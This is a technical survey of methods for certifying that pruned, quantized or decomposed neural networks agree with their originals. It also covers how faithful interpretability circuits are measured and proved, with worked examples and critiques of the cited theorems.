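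Some of the proofs also guarantee very little. α,β-CROWN proved a confidence threshold for 10 of the 40 pruned networks, and VeryDiff proved an equal or lower one for each of them. But for three of the ten, neither tool proved a threshold below δ = 0.9999999, which covers only inputs on which the reference network is almost certain. VeryDiff proved a more useful guarantee, agreement above 90% confidence, in 300 seconds for a network with 40 hidden units, 10% of them pruned. With difference tracking turned off, it had covered only 19% of the region after ten minutes.

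VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 questions. Pruning had lowered the accuracy of 17 of the 40 networks by at least 18 points, but those networks account for only 680 questions. So at least 747 of the counterexamples came from networks whose accuracy was within 1.1 points of the original. The networks in these pairs still disagreed on inputs that the reference network classified confidently. Some of these inputs may never occur in a real collision, because the largest boxes extend three standard deviations in every direction.

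VeryDiff can also fail to prove a true statement about confidence. It replaces "confidence of at least 0.9" with "a lead of at least 2.2 over every other class", which, with five classes, also covers inputs with a confidence as low as 69%. In practice, this left only 10 questions open. Weight changes and depth were more serious limits. On the simpler task of sorting rice grains into two varieties, tracking the difference helped less as pruning and retraining moved the weights further from the originals. It also helped less for networks with four hidden layers than with two.

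### Allowing a small share of exceptions

SimCert takes linear bounds on the difference between the networks, computed layer by layer in much the same way, and turns them into a probability. Suppose the difference always lies between a lower bound L(x) and an upper bound U(x), and x is drawn uniformly from the region. Then

P(|difference| ≤ ε) ≥ P(U ≤ ε) + P(L ≥ −ε) − 1.

PROVEN, an earlier method for single networks, estimates such probabilities with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the inputs. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance. Li and colleagues argue that Bernstein's inequality suits compression well because the difference between the two networks usually varies little across a small region.

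Their example has x between −1 and 1, L(x) = 0.09x − 0.45, U(x) = 0.03x + 0.40 and ε = 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees agreement on 13.9% of inputs and Bernstein's on 23.6%. Both figures are far too low, because the two lines guarantee agreement on 77.8% of inputs. U never exceeds 0.43, and L falls below −0.5 only when x is below −0.56. The method needs an inequality because this percentage is easy to calculate directly for one input variable but not for hundreds.

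In the largest test, Li and colleagues pruned an image classifier with five hidden layers of 2,048 units each. They measured how far 30 pixels of an image could vary before the guarantee failed. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Pruned | ε | Radius for all inputs | Radius for 99.99% (Hoeffding) | Radius for 99.99% (SimCert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
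| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Excluding 0.01% of the inputs from the guarantee increased the radius by 9% to 20%. The rows cannot be compared with each other because Li and colleagues allowed a larger ε for heavier pruning.

The allowed 0.01% is a share of the region's volume, so it does not necessarily mean one failure in 10,000 typical uses. With 30 varying inputs, a box around the original image that is 74% as wide as the whole region contains only 0.01% of its volume. The definition alone would allow the two networks to disagree throughout that box, which contains the inputs most similar to the original image. In these tests, the proof for all inputs rules this out because it covers between 83% and 92% of SimCert's radius. A user who needs agreement close to a particular input should therefore ask for both certificates.

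### Proving the property again instead

Engineers who have verified specific properties of the reference network may not need the compressed network to be equivalent to it. They can instead verify the same properties for the compressed network. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) speeds this up by reusing the original proof.

The verifier in MUC-G4 assumes that the property fails and searches for an input that violates it. It goes through the combinations of units being on or off, and the property holds if every combination leads to a contradiction. Often the states of a few units are enough to cause the contradiction, whatever the others do. MUC-G4 stores each minimal set of such states. For the compressed network, it first checks which stored sets still lead to contradictions, then skips every combination that contains one of them.

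On quantized ACAS Xu networks, at least 90% of the stored sets still worked in every case, and verification was 14.1 times faster on average. Pruning did more damage. After Li and Li removed 20% of the connections from small digit networks, in 16.7% of cases fewer than a fifth of the stored sets still worked. Verification was 9.2 times faster on average, but three cases became much slower. Li and Li measured these speedups against a basic solver they wrote themselves, and they acknowledge that overall performance may still be unsatisfactory. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also transfers certificates to pruned networks, but does so to fit verification problems onto special-purpose hardware.

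Re-proving a property for the compressed network lets the network change in any way the property allows, so it may permit much heavier compression. But it protects only the specified properties, while equivalence also preserves good behaviour that nobody wrote down.

### How large a pair can be certified

The size of the network pairs that can be verified has grown quickly. Teuber and colleagues report that an early method from 2020 handled a pair of digit classifiers with 84 ReLU units in total. VeryDiff's benchmarks include networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. Of the verifiers described above, SimCert has certified the largest pair, the image classifier with 10,240 hidden units and about 23 million weights. An 8-billion-parameter language model is about 350 times larger.

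The certificate for that pair is also narrow, covering only changes to 30 pixels of an image while the rest stay fixed. The radius for all inputs comes from an older tool, NeuroDiff. According to Teuber and colleagues, its published code bounds the change in only one chosen output. If Li and colleagues used it unchanged, the margin rule doesn't apply, because it requires a bound on every logit.

None of these verifiers handles transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Li and colleagues leave them to future work. Transformers are difficult partly because attention multiplies values that both depend on the input. This means a transformer is not piecewise linear, so the case-by-case treatment of ReLUs does not apply.

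Sampling scales much better but gives a weaker guarantee. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study compilers, which rewrite a network to run faster and can change its answers through rounding. Their method runs the original and compiled networks on random variations of an input until it can bound the disagreement rate, with a stated risk of error. If no disagreement appears, about 4,600 samples are enough to show with 99% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, though their test needs more because it repeatedly checks whether it can stop. The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the network, so they could test image models with up to 80 million parameters, including vision transformers. Of 840 checks at the 0.1% level, the method accepted 817, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided.

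These results concern compilation, which changes a network far less than pruning does, but the same method could test a pruned network. Its guarantee covers only the chosen distribution of inputs. Almost all random variations within a high-dimensional ball lie near its edge, so the test gives little evidence about the smallest changes to the original input.

Rounding also limits what the proofs guarantee. Teuber and colleagues note that no available equivalence verifier has a principled argument that its proofs still hold under floating-point arithmetic. The effect of rounding is usually small but not zero. When Li, Zhang and colleagues ran a compiled digit classifier on one input at a time instead of in batches of 256, its answer changed in 4 of 25,088 cases.

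## A semantic contract at the decision boundary

Confidence-based equivalence exempts inputs with small margins, but Lee and colleagues think these inputs matter most. They require a decomposed network to agree with its reference on nearly all inputs near the decision boundary, and they test this on samples instead of proving it.

### Between accuracy and equivalence

Lee and colleagues argue that test accuracy is too weak a standard because test sets are sparse and two networks with similar accuracy can have differently shaped decision boundaries. They consider agreement on every input too strong, because it is usually infeasible to establish and a useful decomposition may not need it. They base their own standard on how a classifier divides the input space into regions and gives each region a class. They treat this division as the classifier's meaning, or semantics. Deep inside a region,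 a small change to the input does not change the class, so they look for changes in meaning at the boundaries between regions.

*As easy as PIE* (2025) also supports the complaint about accuracy. In it, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues trained 30 pruned and 30 unpruned copies of each of several text classifiers and looked for inputs on which the two groups' majority answers differed. In one test, BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Gradually removing half of its weights by magnitude, with retraining along the way, changed the majority answer on 6% of the sentence pairs. Across the experiments, the affected texts tended to be longer and harder to read, and even the unpruned copies were less accurate on them. Pruning also lowered accuracy far more on these inputs than overall, but that is almost automatic, since the majority answers are identical on all other inputs.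 The study didn't measure how close the affected inputs were to a decision boundary.

The idea of a contract comes from software engineering. A sorting module's contract might state that, given a list of numbers, it returns the same numbers in ascending order. Programmers can rely on this without reading the module's code and can swap in a faster module that meets the same contract. Lee and colleagues want engineers to be able to check, repair and reuse parts of a neural network in the same way.

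Lee and colleagues' contract is looser than the software analogy suggests, because it compares the decomposed network as a whole with the reference network and doesn't specify what each component must do. A decomposed network can therefore meet it even if some components are poor at recognising their own class. Assume-guarantee reasoning is closer to the software sense of a contract. A verifier might prove that the first half of a network only produces values between 0 and 1, then assume that range when checking the second half. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* uses this approach to split one large verification problem into smaller ones. Lee and colleagues leave connecting their contract to the separate verification of components for future work.

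### The definitions

Let B be the reference network's decision boundary. For a chosen distance τ, the boundary band is

N_τ = {x : the distance from x to B is at most τ}.

Each of the decomposed network's K components gives a score to one class or group of classes. For inputs drawn from a given distribution, the boundary disagreement is

Dis_τ = P(the two networks choose different classes | x lies in N_τ).

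Lee and colleagues call the condition Dis_τ ≤ ε boundary-aware semantic fidelity.

K complete copies of the reference network would satisfy this condition, so the contract also restricts each component's support, the set of units it uses. The overlap of any two supports, |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ|, must be at most γ, and no component may use more than a share 1 − η of the reference network's units. Suppose one component of a ten-unit network uses units 1 to 5 and another uses units 4 to 8. They share two of the eight units they use in total, so their overlap is 0.25, and each uses half of the network. Both components would meet the limits that Lee and colleagues set in their experiments, γ = 0.5 and η = 0.3.

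A network satisfies global decompositionality, for given values of ε, τ, γ and η, if at least one decomposition of it meets all these conditions. Lee and colleagues regard this as a property of the trained network, not of the method used to divide it. One successful decomposition therefore establishes the property, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out, because another method might succeed.

### How the two imperfect copies score

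The small reference network from the introduction has its boundary at 0.5. With τ = 0.05, the band runs from 0.45 to 0.55 and contains 10% of the inputs. The shifted network disagrees with the reference between 0.50 and 0.52, which is a fifth of the band. The spiked network disagrees only between 0.90 and 0.91, outside the band.

| τ | Share of inputs in the band | Boundary disagreement, shifted | Boundary disagreement, spiked |
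|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 2% | 1% |

With τ = 0.05 and a limit of ε = 0.1, the shifted network fails and the spiked network gets a perfect score. Yet the shifted network changes only answers that the reference network gave with a margin of 0.02 or less, while the spiked network changes answers that had a margin of about 0.4 out of a possible 0.5. Someone who relies on the reference network's confident answers would probably find the spike more alarming.

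The result also depends heavily on τ. Once the band is narrower than the shift, the two networks disagree on every input in the band on one side of the old boundary, so the boundary disagreement is 50%. This happens however small the shift is, so a claim of boundary fidelity means little unless it states τ. A band that covers all inputs gives the ordinary disagreement rate.

The contract misses the spike because the band follows only the reference network's boundary, and the spiked network has two extra boundary points, at 0.90 and 0.91. A band around both networks' boundaries would include these points, and with τ = 0.05 the spiked network's boundary disagreement would be 4.8%. One of the two networks changes its class at every edge of a region of disagreement, so this band would always include those edges. But it would be harder to sample, because nobody knows in advance where a decomposed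 network has new boundaries.

### What agreement near the boundary implies elsewhere

Lee and colleagues write that if two networks agree in a small enough neighbourhood of the boundary, they behave almost identically everywhere. Their theorem is weaker than this. It assumes that Dis_τ is at most ε and that disagreements outside the band make up at most a share δ of all inputs. It concludes that the overall disagreement rate is at most ε + δ. The proof adds the two parts:

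P(disagree) = P(x in band) · Dis_τ + P(disagree and x outside band) ≤ ε + δ.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes a limit on disagreement among the inputs that the contract doesn't test. For the spiked network, the first term is zero and the 1% comes entirely from δ. A network that copied the reference inside the band and chose the other class everywhere else would have perfect boundary fidelity, but with τ = 0.05 it would disagree with the reference on 90% of inputs. The bound is also loose because it drops the factor P(x in band). For the shifted network, it gives 20%, while the full equation gives the true figure of 2%.

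Another theorem lists consequences of global decompositionality, most of which repeat its conditions. The main new consequence is about the confusion matrix, a table of how often a network gives each answer for each true class. Within the band, the two networks' matrices differ by at most 2ε in total, because each changed answer moves one input from one cell to another.

The equation also implies that if two networks disagree on a share d of all inputs, their boundary disagreement is at most d / P(x in band). If the band holds 20% of the inputs, for example, an overall disagreement rate of 2% guarantees a boundary disagreement of at most 10%. But we can't infer a low overall rate from boundary fidelity without knowing δ.

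Measurements suggest δ is often too large to ignore. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed language models mostly change answers that had small margins. *Sirius-Tiamat* reports the same tendency in Laya, a text model with 421 million parameters that chooses between named options. Across six ways of compressing Laya, an average of 23.4% of decisions changed in the fifth of inputs where the original was least confident, and 2.62% in the fifth where it was most confident. If decisions in the middle three fifths changed at least as often as those in the most confident fifth, at least 30% of all changes happened outside the least confident fifth.

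Margins are a weaker guide when compression removes whole units, as the method of Lee and colleagues does. In the same study, a randomly chosen changed decision had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unchanged one 99% of the time under 8-bit quantization. This fell to 78% after removing a tenth of the feed-forward units, and to 72% after removing a quarter of the attention heads.

A bound on the change in the logits would limit δ because, as with epsilon certificates, an answer can change only if its lead over another answer shrinks by at least the margin. *The Sign Code* (2026) combines a similar step with Markov's inequality to limit how often a simplified network disagrees with its original. With two classes, the share of inputs that have a margin above κ and still change class is at most the mean squared change in the gap between the logits, divided by κ². If the root-mean-square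 change is 0.1 and κ is 1, that share is at most 1%. But estimating the mean squared change requires running both networks on inputs outside the band, and anyone who does that can count the disagreements there directly.

### From distances to margins

Computing the distance from an input to a deep network's boundary is intractable in general, so Lee and colleagues replace the band with the inputs in a finite sample S whose margin is at most κ. They measure disagreement as the share of these low-margin inputs on which the two networks choose different classes. Local decompositionality requires this share to be at most ε and keeps the same limits on overlap and size. In their experiments, they choose κ so that 20% of the sample counts as low-margin.

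Another of their theorems is meant to connect this measurement to the original definition. It states that, with probability at least 1 − α, the measured disagreement differs from Dis_τ by at most

√(ln(2/α) / (2|S|)).

This is Hoeffding's inequality, but the sample size should be the number of low-margin inputs rather than |S|, because only those inputs enter the measurement. For 70,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the formula gives a correction of 0.0051. If 20% of those inputs are low-margin, the sample size is 14,000 and the correction is 0.0115.

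The mistake seems to affect only the theorem's statement. Lee and colleagues report a correction of 0.0115 for DBPedia-14, a set of encyclopedia entries on 14 topics, and their figures imply a correction of 0.0348 for AG News, a set of news stories in four categories. The standard test sets contain 70,000 and 7,600 texts, respectively. Using 20% of each as the sample size, or 14,000 and 1,520 texts, reproduces both corrections.

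A larger problem is that the theorem equates a low margin with closeness to the boundary. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the margin, which is a gap between a network's outputs, from the distance between an input and the boundary. Suppose the gap between two logits rises through zero at x = 0.5, with a slope of 10, and later falls to a plateau of 0.04 between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9. With κ = 0.05, the low-margin inputs are the 1% of all inputs that lie within 0.005 of the boundary and the 10% that lie on the plateau.

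Now suppose decomposition moves the boundary to 0.505 and changes nothing else. The networks disagree on half of the inputs within 0.005 of the boundary, but on only 4.5% of the low-margin inputs. With ε = 0.1, the decomposed network passes the practical test but fails the definition the test is meant to approximate. A larger sample would not help, because the two disagreement rates are measured on different sets of inputs.

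How much this matters depends on the network. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if ranking inputs by margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the boundary. They tested 32 image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to alter the predicted class. They used such an attack to estimate the distances. The rank correlations imply that the two orders agreed on 84% to 93% of image pairs for 30 of the classifiers, but on only 64% and 72% for the other two. In the worst case, a margin threshold that flagged 95% of the images close to the boundary would also have flagged 83% of the rest.

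In networks without this training, distances to the boundary may not be meaningful because, as Ngnawé and colleagues note, every input to a fragile network lies close to it. If τ is as large as the changes used in adversarial attacks, the band contains nearly every input, and boundary disagreement is hardly different from ordinary disagreement.

Distance to a boundary is undefined for text, because two different texts differ by at least one token and so no text has others arbitrarily close to it. We could measure distance between embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network, but most points between embeddings don't correspond to any text. We could also count edits. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made small changes to French inputs for six language models. In all six, the quarter of correct answers with the smallest probability margins were the most likely to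 become wrong. So margins carry some information about how close a text is to a boundary.

For continuous inputs, a better estimate of distance is available. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses a first-order approximation, which divides the gap between two logits by how steeply it changes:

distance ≈ (Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x)) / ‖∇Fᵢ(x) − ∇Fⱼ(x)‖.

In the plateau example, this gives the correct distance of 0.005 at x = 0.505, where the gap is 0.05 and the slope is 10. On the plateau, the slope is zero, so the estimate is infinite and those inputs drop out. Ngnawé and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict distances from the classifier's internal features. For the two classifiers with unreliable margins, this raised agreement between the two orders from 64% to 79% for one and from 72% to 81% for the other.

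### How SAVED builds the components

SAVED is the method that Lee and colleagues use to look for a decomposition that meets their contract. It has four stages.

1. For each class k, SAVED makes a copy of the reference network with two outputs: the logit of class k and the highest logit of any other class. The combined answer is the class whose own copy gives it the highest logit. At this stage the decomposed network still agrees with the reference on every input.

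2. SAVED then generates inputs close to the boundary. A gradient-based attack changes an ordinary input until its class changes, but this may carry it well past the boundary. SAVED therefore repeatedly halves the line between the two inputs, keeping the half whose ends have different classes. In the small reference network, the ends 0.40 and 0.72 would become 0.40 and 0.56, then 0.48 and 0.56, then 0.48 and 0.52. Ten halvings would leave them 0.0003 apart.

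3. Next, SAVED learns which units each component needs, using the ordinary and the generated inputs. Each unit has an adjustable number that determines whether the component keeps it. The network runs with every unit fully on or off, but training computes gradients as if the choice were gradual. The loss combines the component's classification error with a penalty that encourages it to drop units, and by default the target is to drop half. The original weights stay fixed.

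4. Finally, SAVED recombines the components and measures their disagreement with the reference on the low-margin inputs in S, the largest overlap between any two components, and the smallest share of units that any component dropped. The decomposition passes only if all three meet their limits.

SAVED removes whole neurons or channels because masking individual weights tends to leave the components using nearly the same units. In convolutional networks, it must then resize the neighbouring layers, including those joined by skip connections.

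Two features of the procedure could work against the contract. The printed algorithm trains each component separately and its loss does not penalise overlap, so the components become distinct only if their classes happen to need different units. The combination rule also compares logits from components that SAVED has pruned separately. If the classification error is ordinary cross-entropy on a component's two outputs, the error depends only on the difference between them. Suppose the component for class A outputs 2.0 for its own class and 1.9 for the others, and the component for class B outputs 1.5 and 0.5. B's component favours its class by a wider margin, but the rule chooses A because 2.0 is greater than 1.5. The fixed weights limit how far the components' logit scales can diverge, but this loss does not keep them aligned.

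A more serious concern is that the printed algorithm learns the masks on S plus the generated inputs, then measures disagreement on S again. Lee and colleagues describe no separate sample for the final measurement. Since their corrections match the standard test sets, either SAVED learned its masks on test inputs, or the experiments used a training sample that the printed algorithm leaves out. They have published their code and saved models, so others can check which happened.

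If SAVED did reuse the sample, the correction of 0.0115 would not be valid, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the choice of decomposition did not depend on the sample. A correction that covered every possible set of masks would be 0.59 even with only 1,000 units in each of 14 components, far above the limit of 0.1. Measuring disagreement on fresh inputs would fix the problem. Reuse would normally make the disagreement look lower than it is, so it would weaken the evidence for the one full success that Lee and colleagues report, for a small BERT model on DBPedia-14, but not for the failures.

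### Text generation and regression

Lee and colleagues define their contract only for classifiers, but the idea of a low margin carries over to a language model's choice of a single token. Felicio derives an approximation for small changes that are as likely to widen the gap between the top two tokens as to narrow it:

flip rate ≈ ρ · E|Δ| / 2,

where ρ is the share of positions per unit of margin close to zero, and E|Δ| is the average change in the gap at positions with small margins. The factor of one half is there because only a narrowing gap can cause a flip. If 1% of positions have a margin below 0.1, ρ is about 0.1. An average change of 0.2 then gives a flip rate of 1%.

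Whole answers are harder to preserve, because one changed token can change everything after it. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,380 maths, knowledge and programming questions under different software settings and compared the answers. In one maths problem, a setting that should not affect the output left the first 46% of the text unchanged and then inserted a single word. The original run reached the correct answer, 26, but the altered run ended with 13.

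Most changes in wording are less harmful. In a configuration where repeated runs gave identical text, storing the attention cache in 8 bits changed 58% of the generated texts but only 3.9% of the grades. A boundary contract for generation would therefore have to state whether "the same output" means the same text, the same final answer or the same grade.

It would also need a margin for the answer as a whole. Suppose an answer counts as close to the boundary if any of its tokens has a low margin. If 1% of tokens have low margins, independently of each other, then 99.3% of 500-token answers count as close, and the restriction excludes almost nothing. Rane found that the smallest margin was exactly zero in 38% of answers, partly because the software reported probabilities at low precision. The 10th percentile of an answer's token margins was more useful. When the changes came from rounding,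 it separated the questions whose grades changed from the rest with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the 8-bit changes the score was only 0.78, because these also affected answers with moderate margins.

A regression network predicts a number, so it has a decision boundary only if someone uses that number to make a decision. If an alarm goes off when a predicted temperature exceeds 80 degrees, the boundary is the set of inputs for which the prediction is exactly 80. A reward model scores answers so that users or training programs can pick the better one, and its boundary lies wherever two answers tie. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examined 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method. In each, at least 88.9% of the changed preferences came from pairs whose scores had differed by less than twice the typical quantization noise. Language models used as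 judges were less predictable, and some changed their preference when the gap was three to five times the noise. If nobody compares the predictions or applies a threshold to them, there is no decision boundary, and epsilon-equivalence is a more natural standard.

In image segmentation, the network assigns a class to every pixel, so the output itself contains boundaries between classes. *MedCore* (2026) prunes MedSAM, a network that outlines structures in medical images, and tries to keep those outlines in place. To a first approximation, an outline moves by the change in the logit divided by the logit's slope across the edge. The usual accuracy measure, the Dice score, can stay high despite such movements because it compares areas. If a square of 100 by 100 pixels grows by one pixel on every side, its Dice score against the original is still 0.98.

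## Circuits that agree with the whole network

A network can meet every standard described so far and still compute its answers differently from the reference network. This matters most in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out what algorithms trained networks have learned. If they claim that 20 attention heads decide which name a language model writes next, they must show that the original model relies on those heads, not only that the heads can produce the right name.

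The usual test is circuit faithfulness, or how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the whole network's behaviour on some task. Researchers measure it by patching (also called ablating) everything outside the circuit.

### Choosing the substitute values

Zero ablation sets the parts outside the circuit to zero. Mean ablation sets each of them to its average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation sets them to the values they take on some other input, such as the same sentence with different names.

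Suppose a unit computes ReLU(a + b − 5), where a belongs to the circuit and b does not, and b equals 5 on every prompt in the study. Mean and resample ablation leave b at 5, so the unit still outputs ReLU(a). Zero ablation sets b to 0, so the unit outputs ReLU(a − 5), which is zero unless a exceeds 5. If b were instead −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, mean ablation would set it to 0, a value it never takes.

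Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed how much these choices matter in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The studies differed in their substitute values, in whether they ablated whole components or only the connections between them, and in whether they ablated at every token or only at some.

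Their main example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2, a small language model, for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The model should give "Mary" a higher logit than "John". The faithfulness score is the difference between these two logits in the circuit, as a percentage of the difference in the whole model. Wang and colleagues reported 87%, using mean ablation of components at chosen tokens.

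When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of components, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit put the right name further ahead of the wrong one than the whole model did. Scores were lower when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated at every token instead of only some. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

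The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after dividing the circuit's lead by the whole model's. If the model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 2 on both, dividing the average leads gives 80%, but averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. On the real prompts, averaging the percentages also gave much higher scores. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few were tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score while matching the model on few individual prompts.

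Miller and colleagues found that the right circuit can depend on the procedure even when the algorithm is known, so these differences don't always mean that one procedure is correct and the others are mistakes. They studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a short program, that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections only passes on each token's position. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, because positions are the same in every input, so the connection seems unnecessary. The same connection seems essential under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

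An earlier comparison judged three search algorithms that relied on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues used resampled connections for both the search and the reference circuit, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. In the example about names, zero ablation suits someone who wants the circuit to include whatever decides that a name comes next, while mean ablation suits someone who only wants to know how the model picks the name.

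### Faithful circuits with a proof

Hadad and colleagues add that a circuit can match the network on every tested input and still fail when one of those inputs changes slightly. They therefore define two properties that must hold over continuous ranges. Here f(z) is the whole network's output on input z, and f_C(z | α) is the circuit's output when everything outside it has the values α.

A circuit is input-robust if, for one fixed α and every z in a region Z,

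|f_C(z | α) − f(z)| ≤ δ.

This is epsilon-equivalence between the circuit and the network. A circuit is patching-robust if, for each input x in a chosen sample,

|f_C(x | α) − f(x)| ≤ δ

for every α that the outside parts take on some input in Z. This extends resample ablation from a few substitute inputs to a continuous range of them.

To prove input robustness, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network for the verifier α,β-CROWN, as Teuber and colleagues did with their pairs. Both halves receive the same input. For patching robustness, the full network instead runs on z while the circuit runs on x. At each step, the full network's values replace those of the parts missing from the circuit. The verifier lets z vary over the region and compares the circuit's output with f(x).

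The search for a circuit is greedy. It starts with the whole network and goes through the components one at a time, from the last layer to the first, removing each one if the circuit still meets the requirement without it. Hadad and colleagues ran this search in two versions, one that checked the requirement only on three sample images and one that required a proof from the verifier over small regions around them. The table shows the results for input robustness, with everything outside the circuit set to zero.

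| Network | Components | Kept when checked on samples | Kept when proved | Sample-checked circuits that were robust | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

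Checking on samples took less than half a second per circuit. The proved circuits are all robust by construction, so the interesting results are how often the sample-checked circuits failed and how few extra components a proof required. However, the regions were very small, with limits of 0.001 to 0.015 on the change to each input value. When Hadad and colleagues raised the limit for the digit network from 0.01 to 0.05, none of the sample-checked circuits was robust, and the proved circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons, too many to explain much.

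The proofs also cover only one output. For the three classifiers, Hadad and colleagues limited the change in the correct class's logit to 2 or 5 but did not limit the other logits, so a circuit could pass and still predict another class. In another test, on the digit network, they required the winning class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. This requirement is closer to preserving the network's prediction, and 73% of the sample-checked circuits met it. Proved circuits averaged 12.0 neurons, compared with 5.2 for the sample-checked ones.

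Their results for patching robustness extend the finding of Miller and colleagues to image networks. Depending on the network, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zero ablation stayed faithful over the whole range of substitute values, as did 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation. These figures exclude checks that timed out, which were 31% of the checks for the CIFAR-10 network.

Patching robustness is a weaker test than it sounds, because the substitute values come from near-copies of the original image. The parts outside the circuit keep almost their original values, and so most of their information about the image. If the region shrinks to the original image alone, even an empty circuit passes. On the digit network, proved circuits kept 11.3 neurons when pixels could change by up to 0.005, and 23.2 when they could change by up to 0.05. In a later experiment that required both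 kinds of robustness, one search removed every neuron and still met the requirement, a case that Hadad and colleagues excluded. Taking substitute values from very different images would show more about whether the circuit produces the network's behaviour, but it would be harder to prove that a circuit passes.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

The whole network is always perfectly faithful to itself, so a circuit is informative only if it is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards, using a network that combines six nodes with XOR (exclusive or). XOR returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, so two equal inputs cancel. The network's inputs are x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and its nodes are

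v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0.

The pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if it outputs x₂ on all four inputs.

| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node breaks the circuit | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
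| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ |

The circuit containing all six nodes is not locally minimal, because v₆ can be removed without breaking it. The circuit containing only v₁ to v₅ is locally minimal, because removing any one of its nodes breaks it, although Hadad and colleagues use it as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal.

A locally minimal circuit can still be larger than necessary. Suppose a network outputs v₁ − v₂ + v₃ for x between 0 and 1, where v₁ and v₂ both compute ReLU(x) and v₃ is x itself. Removing any one of these changes the output, so the greedy search removes nothing. But removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which is faithful, and v₃ alone would also be enough. Lahav and Katz met the reverse problem, where either of two neurons could be removed but not both.

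One greedy pass always ends in a subset-minimal circuit if the requirement is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both kinds of robustness is monotonic under two conditions. The region that supplies substitute values must contain the input region, and any mixture of values that components take on different inputs must also occur on some single input. Taken literally, the second condition rules out almost every deep network, because each layer's values determine the next layer's. One layer's values from one image therefore can't normally occur with the next layer's values from another.

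If monotonicity holds, it also makes the smallest circuit easier to find. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the whole network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest group that meets this condition is a smallest faithful circuit. For the digit network, Hadad and colleagues checked the 6,579 groups of up to three neurons. This gives only a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, because larger blocking sets may exist. As monotonicity predicts, no greedy circuit was smaller than its bound, and some matched it.

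### A circuit that survives changes to the dataset

A proof about a finished circuit doesn't show that another researcher would find the same one. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Méloux and colleagues that one popular search method returns markedly different circuits when someone paraphrases the prompts. Anani and colleagues therefore certify the search, so that a circuit stays the same when someone adds, deletes or replaces a few of the examples that define the behaviour.

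The method works with any search algorithm. It makes 1,000 random copies of the dataset, deleting each example with probability p, and runs the algorithm on every copy. It includes a component in the final circuit if the component appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, and rejects it if it is absent from more than a share τ. It treats the remaining components as undecided and excludes them too.

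The guarantee works because an edit matters only in copies that keep the edited example. With r edits, all the edited examples disappear from a copy with probability pʳ, so the edits can change a component's share by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ therefore stays above one half as long as

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2.

In the main image experiments, p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95. The guarantee covers only one edit, because one edit can lower a share from 0.95 to no less than 0.55, but two could lower it to 0.31. With other settings, the guarantee covered up to 59 edits on larger datasets.

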